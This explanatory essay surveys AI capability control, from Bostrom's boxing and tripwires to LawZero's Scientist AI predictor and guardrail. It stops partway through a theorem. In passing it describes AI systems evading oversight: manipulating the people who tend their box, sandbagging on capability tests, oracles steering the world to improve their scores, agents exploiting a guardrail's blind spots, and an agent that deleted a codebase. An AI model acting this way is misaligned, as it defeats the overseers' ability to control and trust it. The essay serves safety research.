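# Keeping AI Controllable by Limiting Its Capabilities, and Whether Limited Systems Can Be Combined into General or Dangerous Ones

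## What does it mean to control an AI system by limiting what it can do?

AI capability control means keeping an artificial intelligence system safe by restricting what it can do, know or affect. A company might train a model on text that leaves out virology, run it on a computer with no internet connection, or promise not to build any system above a certain level of ability. Proposals differ over whether to restrict autonomy, breadth of skill or intelligence, but none depends on giving the system good goals. Making a system pursue the objectives its developers intend is a separate project, called alignment.

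Both projects respond to the prospect of losing control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. It notes that alignment is sufficient for control but not strictly necessary, since strong enough safety measures might contain a misaligned system. Limits on what the system can do are one such measure. It remains unsettled how real the danger is. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the studies lean towards the danger but have serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. The studies covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict does not reflect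 the newest systems in use.

### What a system can do and what it wants

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* deals with AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom starts from a familiar problem in economics. A house buyer who hires someone to view houses cannot tell how many that person really visited, and the person may care more about the fee than about finding the right house. The developers of a very capable AI would have the same problem with their system. Bostrom divided the remedies into capability control methods and motivation selection methods. According to a glossary entry on the EA Forum, the first restrict what the AI can do and the second restrict what it wants to do. What a system "wants" here means the outcomes it tends to bring about.

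An AI system will undermine human control only if it has both the ability and the tendency to do so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes. In principle, then, removing either one would be enough. But the two remedies differ when someone designs or instructs a system to undermine control, which the same report says could happen out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control. A system that lacked the ability couldn't comply, whoever gave the instruction, unless someone restored that ability.

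Bostrom listed four kinds of capability control, including boxing, stunting and tripwires, which the philosopher John Danaher explained in a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Boxing limits how the system can interact with the world. A physical box denies it robot arms and other ways to act, and might also need metal shielding, because a clever enough system could in principle use its own circuits to emit radio waves. An informational box restricts what passes in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Stunting handicaps the system itself with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires shut a project down when detectors find an escape attempt, a jump in ability or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing.

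Unlike the other methods, incentive methods leave the system's abilities alone and arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Danaher thought they overlapped with motivation selection. In Bostrom's example, the system values secret number sequences, or tokens, which its designers hand over one at a time. The first token brings 99% of the satisfaction the system can ever get, the next brings 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carries a risk below 1%. If losing one token ends the supply, a defector can expect at most 0.98 of the remaining satisfaction, while a cooperator can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so cooperating is slightly better. Bostrom did not think anyone should count on this, because the system might come to distrust the people holding the tokens and take precautions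 against them.

Bostrom thought all these methods were useful for a while but insufficient in the end. *Superintelligence 20*, from an online reading group on the book, describes capability control as a short-term measure and says people will at some point want to select the system's motivations. A box needs an opening, since a system that nobody can consult is useless, and a clever system might manipulate the people at the opening. In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom points out that human hackers already get into computers with no network connection by tricking employees, and says of a superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will out". A system stunted too much is just another dull piece of software, while one stunted too little works around the handicap. Even a strong reasoner given only facts about peptide chemistry might not stay narrow,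 because the facts could bear on other fields in ways nobody has noticed.

Even a successful limit may only buy time, because someone else's unrestricted system may then overtake the limited one. *Superintelligence 13* observes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without making its full abilities safe to use. It adds that this view might be too pessimistic, since a restricted system could still help people reach a more stable situation.

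Some readers thought Bostrom overstated the difficulty. The reviewer Brian Clegg, quoted by the reading group, wanted more thought given to simply cutting the power, at the power station if necessary. In the talk, Bostrom answers this kind of objection by saying that people come to depend on such systems, as they have on the internet, which has no obvious off switch. He adds that an intelligent adversary would plan around the attempt.

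These arguments concern superintelligence, and they lose force as systems get weaker. Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), accepts the core of them. A superintelligence might follow strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise while they were under way. A system capped below human level at any cognitive task would also not be a superintelligence, which by definition is vastly better than humans at all of them. But Carlsmith expects the most plausible routes to safe superintelligence to rely heavily on the work of less capable systems, some of them narrow or non-agentic, and he considers limits on those systems clearly key. Bostrom's verdict is therefore an argument against relying on limits permanently, but not against using them on systems that people can still outthink. Limits also don't have to compete with alignment. *Position: AI Safety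 Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) treats the ability to overrule a system as a complement to alignment, most needed where the system's default behaviour turns out to be unsafe or people disagree about it.

### Where a limit can sit

A limit can sit in the trained model, in the interface around the model, or in rules about what people may build.

When a limit is in the model, the model lacks the knowledge or skill. Developers can filter the training data, train on only one kind of task, or try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a finished model. When the limit is in the interface, the model may well have the ability, but the surrounding system doesn't provide the data or affordances it would need. An affordance is a way of acting on the world that someone has given the system, such as sending a message or running code. A bank's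 chatbot that can look up opening hours but not account balances has an interface limit.

A system that only answers questions may still be capable of much more. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that controlling even that raises considerable challenges. Bostrom also counted a pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle, according to the reading group's *Superintelligence 15*. A calculator has no further abilities, but a general oracle would, so its safety would depend on the interface. Bostrom thought that anyone able to make a good general oracle could probably make a generally capable AI.

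This matters when a developer has to argue that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates two claims a developer might make. One is that the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it from doing so. That claim depends on further assurances, for instance that nobody will modify the system to get around the restrictions or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other claim is that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. This is far stronger and far harder to show, partly because it must hold even when the system is connected to other things. The paper counts a model's trained refusals as support for this stronger claim, which seems generous. Refusal is closer to motivation than to capability, since a model that declines to explain something may still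 contain the knowledge.

Rules limit AI systems by restricting the people who build and use them. A law, treaty or company policy could forbid training runs above some amount of computing power, or forbid connecting certain models to a power grid. Nothing inside the system enforces such a rule, so it works only as well as the inspections and penalties behind it. But a rule can stop a less careful developer from building a system, which a company cannot do by boxing its own systems.

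Writers use the terms slightly differently. Bostrom's "capability control" covers limits in both the model and the interface, while Carlsmith uses the phrase only for limits in the model and treats everything around the model as the system's environment.

### Components and composite systems

Few AI products consist of a single model. A component is a model, tool or program in a larger system, and a composite system is several components joined so that one can use the output of another. A phone that tells its owner to leave early for an appointment is a composite system. Its calendar supplies the time and place, a traffic program estimates the journey time, and a speech model reads the result aloud.

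The parts of a combined system are often joined by a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to memory, tools or other models. A travel assistant's scaffold might pass a customer's request to a language model, run the train search specified in the model's reply, return the results to the model, and repeat these steps until the reply names a ticket to buy.

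An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions that affect the world. For example, a system that tries to get someone to Lyon by noon, buys a train ticket, and books a coach when it detects that the train isn't running is an agent, unlike a website that lists train times. Both could use the same language model, and people disagree about whether the scaffold, the software around the model, is what makes the first system an agent.

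A doctor's practice might have two components, each with a working interface limit. The first can read private records but can only show summaries on a screen at the front desk. The second cannot read records but can email any text it receives to any address it receives. If someone then writes a few lines of code that pass the summaries to the second component, perhaps so that patients get their test results sooner, the joined system can disclose a record to anyone with an email address.

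Both limits still hold here, because the reader cannot send anything and the mailer cannot open the files. An inspector who tested either one alone would correctly conclude that it could not leak a record, but the two together can. This is recombination, which means joining limited components so that the whole can do what each part was deliberately prevented from doing.

A person can also connect the two components, as when a receptionist copies text from one window into another. But not every connection restores the capabilities that the limits removed. If the mailer accepts only a date and a time, which it inserts into a fixed appointment reminder, very little of a record can get through. What the combined system can do therefore depends on what passes between the components, as well as on what each can do alone.

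### Three questions about any limit

Arguments about limits tend to run together three questions that have separate answers:

- Does the limit hold in the one system it applies to?
- Does joining that system to others undo it?
- Will people keep the limit when removing it pays?

In the doctor's practice, the answers can easily differ. The block on the reader's outgoing messages may work perfectly, yet joining the reader to the mailer still leaks records. Or the mailer may accept only dates and times, so that joining the two does no harm, but the practice manager, tired of complaints about slow results, gives the reader its own email account. The manager has then removed an inconvenient limit, which is different from recombination.

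These questions also require different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test whether a limit holds, though the results aren't always reliable because a capable model may deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities, which is called "sandbagging". To find out whether combining a system with others undoes its limit, engineers have to know what it will be connected to, and the maker of a component often cannot know that. Whether people will keep the limit depends on money, competition and law, so testing the software cannot settle it.

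In Danaher's account, Bostrom expected that developers might lose patience with tripwires that kept halting their work, and that some sponsors would not accept a boxed system's reduced usefulness. *Position*, which argues for stronger control, concedes that a badly designed control layer can make a useful system brittle and hard to deploy. These are expectations rather than measurements, but the current market offers some support for them. The leading models of late 2026 are general, with one model handling code, law, medicine and mathematics, and companies increasingly sell them as agents that work for long stretches without a person approving each step. A developer who strictly limits breadth or autonomy gives up part of what customers are paying for.

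## Which properties are said to make an AI system dangerous, and can they be separated?

Anyone who wants to make an AI system safe by withholding capacities has to decide which ones to withhold. Three works from early 2025 each divide an AI system's capacities into a few properties, but their lists differ. Someone who follows one list may not think to limit a property that it leaves out.

### Three lists of properties

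*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that an AI system is most dangerous when its autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval, generality is how many different kinds of task it can do, and intelligence is how well it performs the tasks within its scope. AGI usually means an AI system that can do the cognitive tasks people can do, but Aguirre suggests reading the letters A-G-I as these three properties. Aguirre considers "human-level" a poor yardstick because people vary enormously, and AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In March 2025, Aguirre thought that only humans combined high levels of all three properties.

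*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) begins from agents instead of AGI. Its three "pillars of agency" are intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence means acquiring and using knowledge. Goal-directedness means preferring, and tending to bring about, one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program that favours winning over losing is goal-directed. A

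 picture-sorting program rewarded in training only for accurate probabilities is not, but it acquires a preference if one category counts double. A language model trained only to match the patterns of human text also lacks goal-directedness, though the later training that turns it into an assistant typically supplies some.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The scores are meant to help regulators compare agents, not to explain catastrophe. Efficacy is how much a system can perceive and change its surroundings, so a program that executes trades has higher efficacy than one that only recommends them. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single aim directly, to balancing many subgoals, to setting its own goals.

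| | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without direction | Autonomy | No separate property | Autonomy |
| Means of affecting the world | Mostly within autonomy | Affordances | Efficacy |
| Pursuing outcomes | Mostly within autonomy | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Range of tasks | Generality | Within intelligence | Generality |
| Skill at those tasks | Intelligence | Intelligence | Spread over efficacy and goal complexity |

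The rows match only roughly. What Aguirre calls autonomy covers two things that Bengio and colleagues treat separately. One is the resources someone may have given a system, such as an email account and a budget. The other is a tendency to bring about certain outcomes, which the system may have acquired in training. An administrator can close the account in a minute, but changing the tendency requires retraining the model and then checking whether the retraining worked.

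The third list almost leaves out skill. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A mediocre Go program would get much the same scores, because none of the four scales measures how well it plays. Leaving out skill may not matter for a Go program, but it would matter for a system that designs proteins.

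### AlphaFold, a lawn mower and a car

Aguirre's list has spread most widely. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, reprinted the essay's diagram of three overlapping circles and placed examples in it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in one narrow field and little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower works autonomously, but it can only mow and has little intelligence. The document counts both as easy to control. Its third example is a hypothetical car that drives better than any person, with high autonomy and high intelligence. The document rates the risk of losing control of the car as negligible because it can do so little besides drive.

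The *Singapore Consensus* also lists a line of research for removing each property: training systems that lack agency, keeping risky fields out of a system's range, and limiting its skill. When the group revised its priorities in 2026, it kept the diagram and the examples but changed the entry under autonomy to sandboxing, a form of boxing. It cited as a warning an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, a sandbox limits an agent's affordances but may leave it just as goal-directed.

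The car is the weakest of the examples. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored a Waymo robotaxi at 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, which is high on their scales, and at 2 for generality. Aguirre also notes that driving is only nominally a narrow task, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world before it is reliable enough to trust. A car that drives better than any person would presumably have to make sense of roadworks, a child chasing a ball and a police officer waving it through a red light. It would still be unable to do unrelated tasks such as filing a tax return, but its "low generality" would describe what it was built to do more than how much it had to learn.

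The diagram's adoption shows that researchers find it useful for sorting their work, but it doesn't test the idea. The support also isn't fully independent, because Bengio and colleagues credit their pillars partly to the physicist Max Tegmark, who helped coordinate the writing of the 2025 document, and Yoshua Bengio sat on its planning committee.

### Is it enough to remove one property?

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI system poses the dangers they describe only if it is intelligent, has affordances, and is goal-directed, so eliminating any one of these properties "would be sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". On this view, a developer could completely remove whichever property is easiest to give up and leave the other two alone.

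The same paper treats each property as a matter of degree, but joining the properties with "and" treats each one as either present or absent. Danger might instead behave like a sum, in which each property contributes separately, or like a product, in which each one multiplies the effect of the others. None of these sources gives such a formula, so the numbers below, which score each property from 0 to 1, are only an illustration.

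| Scores for the three properties | Danger as a sum | Danger as a product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (no limits) | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 (a small cut to each) | 2.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 (the same total cut, all on one) | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0.9, 0.9 (one removed) | 1.8 | 0 |

If danger is the sum of the properties, a cut of a given size reduces it equally whichever property is cut, so a developer should make whichever cuts are easiest. Removing one property entirely still leaves two thirds of the danger. If danger is the product of the properties, the same total cut reduces it more when it all falls on one property, and removing that property entirely eliminates the danger, as in the logical version.

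If danger is the product of these properties, an increase in one can offset the near-complete removal of another. The table's scale stops at 1, but intelligence has no known ceiling. A system with a tenth of the autonomy and ten times the intelligence would be as dangerous as the original, so a limit that was tight enough for one model would need tightening for a more intelligent one.

One published scale mixes the additive and multiplicative rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score a system's efficacy by how much it can change its environment and whether it operates in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. Each step up on either count adds one level, as in a sum, but a system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment, as in a product. A system acting directly in the physical world therefore drops from 5 to 4 to 3 as its powers shrink from comprehensive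 to intermediate to constrained, and then to 0 when it can only observe. These levels are rough judgements made in advance, not measurements. But if danger does follow this pattern, the last cut reduces it more than the earlier two combined, so a developer who stops at constrained powers misses most of the benefit.

Aguirre's legal proposal looks like the logical version. Developers of systems high in all three properties would be liable for harm whether or not they were at fault, while those who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would be liable only for negligence. A law needs a threshold somewhere, and this one gives companies a reason to build safer kinds of AI, but it also gives them a reason to keep one property just below the threshold. Aguirre describes a chief executive or military commander who relies on a much faster and more capable system, and whose role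 shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". That system would have low autonomy on paper because a person is in charge, even though that person could have very little control.

Aguirre ranks risks in finer steps than the liability rule does. The essay's chapter on tool AI, meaning AI built for people to use and not to act for itself, is also online as Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. It ranks systems with only one of the three properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model or AlphaGo, as the least problematic. Systems with two carry higher risk and need "major efforts to manage".

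Bengio and colleagues propose an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals and very few affordances, or ways to act on the world. They limit both properties because they think safety measures need redundancy. If each limit failed independently one time in ten, both would fail together one time in a hundred. But the paper also describes a way that both would fail at once. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks the AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carries out the answers. The program would supply both the goal and the means of acting. To address this, the paper proposes a further check on each question and answer, so the design doesn't rely on the two limits alone.

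### Harm that needs no autonomy

So far "danger" has meant loss of control. The case for removing one property is much weaker when people deliberately misuse a system, because they supply the goals and can act on its output themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their goal-free AI to design a bioweapon or write propaganda tailored to particular voters.

Aguirre makes a similar exception in a footnote, saying that an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should probably face stricter regulation "even if narrow and passive". In the diagram of three circles, it would sit beside AlphaFold, among the systems that are easy to control. It may well be easy to control, but it would still be dangerous if the person controlling it wanted to cause harm.

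The chapter on tool AI explains why obedience can make an AI system more dangerous. Someone with enough money can already try to hire chemists to develop a new chemical weapon, but assembling a team and persuading its members to do something plainly illegal is hard. A skilled and obedient AI removes that obstacle. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough if companies manage access responsibly, but expects people to remove the safeguards from powerful models released for anyone to modify.

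Accidents don't require all three properties either. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian without knowing any chemistry, and a badly designed lawn mower with very little intelligence can injure someone. The rule that danger requires every property at once therefore applies to only one kind of harm. The risk of misuse depends mainly on the system's skill in a dangerous field and who has access to it, while the risk of accidents depends mainly on its reliability and physical power.

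### Do the properties vary independently?

Even for loss of control, the advice to remove one property is useful only if developers can keep the others. Aguirre concedes in another footnote that this is harder than it looks, because pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the other two. Aguirre's example is a system so general and capable that people could easily make it autonomous.

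These properties are hard to separate partly because the categories overlap. In a table of human abilities that AI systems still lacked, Aguirre lists planning under "core cognitive capabilities", next to reasoning, but a few paragraphs later counts it towards autonomy. Both choices are reasonable, because a system that plans well will do better at hard problems and can also go longer without instructions. A developer who improves a system's planning therefore increases both its cognitive capability and its autonomy.

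Skill and autonomy are also linked because people can leave a system alone for longer when it makes fewer errors, even if its developers worked only on accuracy. Aguirre points out that a task of 20 steps, all of which have to be right, needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed even half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). At 99.5%, the same task succeeds about nine times in ten. If errors are unrelated and nobody corrects them, cutting the error rate from 3% to 0.5% lengthens the task that a system can finish half the time from about 23 steps to about 138. Aguirre thinks the general systems of early 2025 still behaved like tools largely because they were not yet good enough for anyone to trust them with complicated actions.

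People still decide whether to let a system run unsupervised, so autonomy seems to be the easiest property to withhold. It also seems to be among the easiest to add back. Aguirre estimated a 90% chance that agency would reach human level by combining existing models with known techniques, and a 5% chance that it would by simply making the models bigger. These are one person's estimates, but they fit Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's comparison of two chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, scored 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for goal complexity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had stronger reasoning and could operate a computer, scored one point higher on each. Both scored 3 for generality, so a developer can raise several properties at once without making a system more general.

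The framework's four example systems also show that autonomy and generality don't always rise together. The Waymo car has twice the autonomy score of ChatGPT-3.5 but a lower generality score. Because the four systems were picked to illustrate the framework, they can't show what is typical.

Breadth and skill are harder to separate. Aguirre explains that training a language model on the seemingly narrow task of predicting text produces a general system because predicting text well takes many different abilities. Bengio and colleagues see breadth as part of an agent's intelligence, because a wider range of possible thoughts and a richer set of concepts let it choose its actions more precisely. They therefore treat a narrow system as one with restricted intelligence, not as a fully intelligent system that covers fewer subjects.

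AlphaFold shows that an AI system can be highly skilled without being general. It predicts protein structures better than people do, and by Aguirre's figure it used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at almost any well-defined task for which they can construct a score. Protein folding and Go suit that approach. Driving suits it less well because the unusual situations that cause crashes can come from any part of life. Skill probably depends least on breadth when the task is closed and a program can score the answer.

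### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Some alignment researchers reject the idea that these properties can be adjusted separately. They argue that general intelligence is a single capacity that a system either has or lacks. They compare it to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing completeness is different in kind from one that has it. They argue that human thought crossed a similar line when people became able to invent new concepts and build further concepts from them. They add that every step of general reasoning aims at some result, so goal-directedness comes with generality. If they are right, nobody can build a highly intelligent, general system that pursues no goals, and a system without the general capacity will never do transformative work.

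One reply is that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games and understanding language each required a core of general intelligence, but engineers later built systems that did them piecemeal. Another reply draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with computers. Turing completeness takes very little machinery, since a computer with only one kind of instruction can have it. If generality is like that, AI systems may have reached it long ago without anything dramatic happening.

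A third reply is that there may be a threshold, but progress towards it is likely to be steady. The sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … shows how something that grows smoothly can have an effect that suddenly runs away. The sum is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when *r* is 0.8 and 10 when *r* is 0.9, but it has no finite value when *r* is 1. Anyone watching the sum would see it climbing well before *r* reached 1, whereas on the all-or-nothing view there would be little useful warning.

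The all-or-nothing view is hard to test because its supporters allow for a weak form of general intelligence. A system might acquire this capacity but still rely mostly on older, specialised methods, and from outside it would look like any other capable program. Engineers have built skills separately in the past, which counts against the view but doesn't rule out a threshold that still lies ahead. The narrower claim that goals come with general reasoning is the part of the view that matters most to anyone designing a limit, because Bengio and colleagues' proposal depends on that claim being false.

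### What benchmark scores show

Test results offer more direct evidence on whether abilities rise together. If models that answer law questions well also tend to be good at algebra, a statistician can summarise much of their performance in one number, called a general factor. Researchers have found such a factor by comparing the benchmark scores of many language models, though it leaves some of the differences between models unexplained. Aguirre similarly thinks that progress in one of the abilities AI systems still lacked in early 2025 usually brings progress in others, but that the correlations are imperfect and may differ from those in people.

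Such findings suggest that a language model's skills usually improve together, but they don't show that the skills have to. Developers train most language models on similar text, and a bigger budget tends to improve every skill at once, which would produce a general factor even if each skill could be trained separately. The language models sampled were also built to be broad. Testing decathletes would similarly show that good runners tend to be good jumpers, but not whether a coach could train someone only in the shot put. And because most of these tests consist of questions with marked answers, a high score is little evidence that a model can also work for hours without supervision.

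## Can an AI system be highly intelligent without being an agent?

Scientist AI is the most developed design for an AI system that would be highly intelligent without being an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this goal-free AI in 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of the proposal into a mathematical argument for safety. Several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director.

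The design centres on a predictor, a model that only estimates how probable statements are. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor might return 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". The 2025 proposal named three uses for such a system: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping people develop more capable AI without relying on agents.

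In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio compared the predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people will do something foolish with it. But a climate model covers only one subject. Researchers who think that goals come with general reasoning would expect the predictions of a system that can reason about everything to depend on how people will use them.

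### Oracles before Scientist AI

Much of the earlier work on question-answering oracles, including the study by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, was about how to contain a superintelligence that had already been built. Bengio and colleagues instead try to control how the system learns, so that it is unlikely to develop any preferences.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers expected to train an oracle by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of what it does. An oracle trained to be right as often as possible in the future could score better by interfering with the world. It might give a false answer today that leads people to buy it more computing power, or it might make the world easier to predict, in the worst case by getting rid of people. LawZero gives the smaller example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can make an accurate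 prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as today's language models, but developers would first rewrite it so that every record is true. *The Scientist AI*, published by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues in March 2026, gives the example of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. His claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but a record stating that he wrote it is true.

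The 2026 paper calls this rewriting contextualisation. Bengio (2025) called it a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Contextualisation turns direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements into factual observations, and almost everything else into communication acts, which record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

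People mostly want to know whether a claim is true, not who made it. For most claims nobody can supply the answer, so the predictor has to treat the claim's truth as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that it infers. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted x, the training procedure must include "x is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion. The predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true even in fields such as history, where nearly all the evidence is what people said.

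The source labels matter because repetition is not always evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new battery lasts ten years. A magazine would report that it lasts ten years with 90% probability if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. The report raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. An independent report of the same quality raises it to 0.9, but a copy of the first report leaves it at 0.75, as do a thousand posts from people who would praise the battery however long it lasted. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claims, whereas a predictor trained on contextualised data would mainly learn about the people making them.

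No one has published a method for doing this. Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements for contextualisation and say they do not provide a completed algorithm. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio still wrote of Scientist AI's "design requirements" in *AI Safety*.

The gap matters because someone has to decide what counts as a fact. The paper treats published scientific theories as communication acts, yet it gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. LawZero's example is "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", which is neither a single measurement nor a proof. Both statements are true, but a pipeline that sorts billions of records would have to decide what counts as a fact in far less settled cases.

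### What the predictor learns to match

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a starting set of probabilities, the prior, on the evidence. This is written Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), where y is the statement in question, x is the context, P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the set of n contextualised records. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions, so it favours one fact that accounts for many records over a separate explanation for each.

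Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for every statement, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. Q's training error is zero only if it gives the same probability as Pₙ for every question. For harder questions, the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and Q estimates how likely each one is. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer can safely be less trustworthy than Q, because Q evaluates whatever it produces.

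Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers follow from the prior and the data, and not from any preference about what effects the answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor. More computing power brings Q closer to Pₙ, but not necessarily to the truth.

The paper also proves that unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% where the posterior is below 90%, becomes rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that Q converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions people will ask, which is already most of the conclusion.

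### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. For example, a developer could not release several versions and keep the one with the best effects. Developers can include records of an answer's effects in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

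The predictor can still learn about consequences. It might learn that announcing a fuel shortage causes panic buying, because past announcements have done so. But training never scores it on whether its own announcement causes panic buying.

Bengio and colleagues define this property by swapping futures that are equally likely given the past, and requiring training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. They illustrate the symmetry with a marker that moves left or right along a number line and is partly influenced by the predictions people release. If left and right are mirror images, an invariant predictor's push on the marker at −3 must be equal and opposite to its push at +3. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, because that would require pushing right at both points. It could still steer the marker to 0 by pushing right at −3 and left at +3. The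 symmetry prevents a predictor from favouring one outcome over its equally likely mirror image, but it doesn't prevent all steering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the property is hard to test by watching how a system behaves.

Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling. If voters trust the system enough, a candidate's chance of winning might become 90% if the system announces 90%, or 10% if it announces 10%. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. Such predictions would be less accurate in the real world, where people act on them.

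In the 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates what would happen if a particular answer, q, were released. An answer is consistent if q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), where "do" means that someone sets the answer to q. In the election example, both 10% and 90% would be consistent. Ordinary program code, rather than the predictor, then chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. The approach draws on 2017 work on oracles by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such "what if" questions is still an open problem.

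### How the guardrail decides

A disinterested predictor would estimate the chance that a recipe produces a poison as readily as the chance of rain, so the code around it runs a check before releasing an answer. The code uses the same predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and how likely it is if the answer is withheld. Designers describe the harm in ordinary language instead of writing a mathematical formula for it.

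The guardrail compares the two probabilities as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If harm has probability 0.001 when the code withholds the answer and 0.01 when it releases the answer, the log-odds are about −6.91 and −4.60. The rise is 2.31, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the answer.

| Probability of harm without the answer | Probability with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Result at a threshold of 1 |
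|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.31 | Withhold |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Release |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.81 | Release |

In the last two rows, the rule blocks an answer that adds two chances in a million but releases one that adds ten in a hundred, because log-odds measure roughly how many times more likely the harm becomes. Designers may want such strictness for a catastrophe that is very unlikely to begin with, but they would probably need a lower threshold for a common harm.

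The comparison also depends on silence being the cautious choice. It is for a question about making a toxin, but not for one from a doctor treating a poisoned patient, who might die without the answer. Bengio and colleagues say such settings need a separate analysis.

The guardrail could also check other AI systems. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the surrounding code would decide whether to allow it. But a capable agent might learn which proposals the predictor misjudges. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest would be "hopeless", because an imperfect guardrail always leaves some way past it. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent does not learn to exploit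 the guardrail's errors.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

A predictor that checks the safety of its own answers will approve harmful ones if it underestimates harm. The theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces one that underestimates harm.

It starts with a harmful event, H, and a limit, A, on how much the whole system may raise the log-odds of H. A predictor, Q, counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise them by more than A, compared with never answering anything:

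logit Pₙ(H | guarded Q in use) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers) > A

Here "logit" means log-odds. The probabilities come from the honest posterior, Pₙ, so the theorem measures danger by what the data support rather than by what would actually happen.

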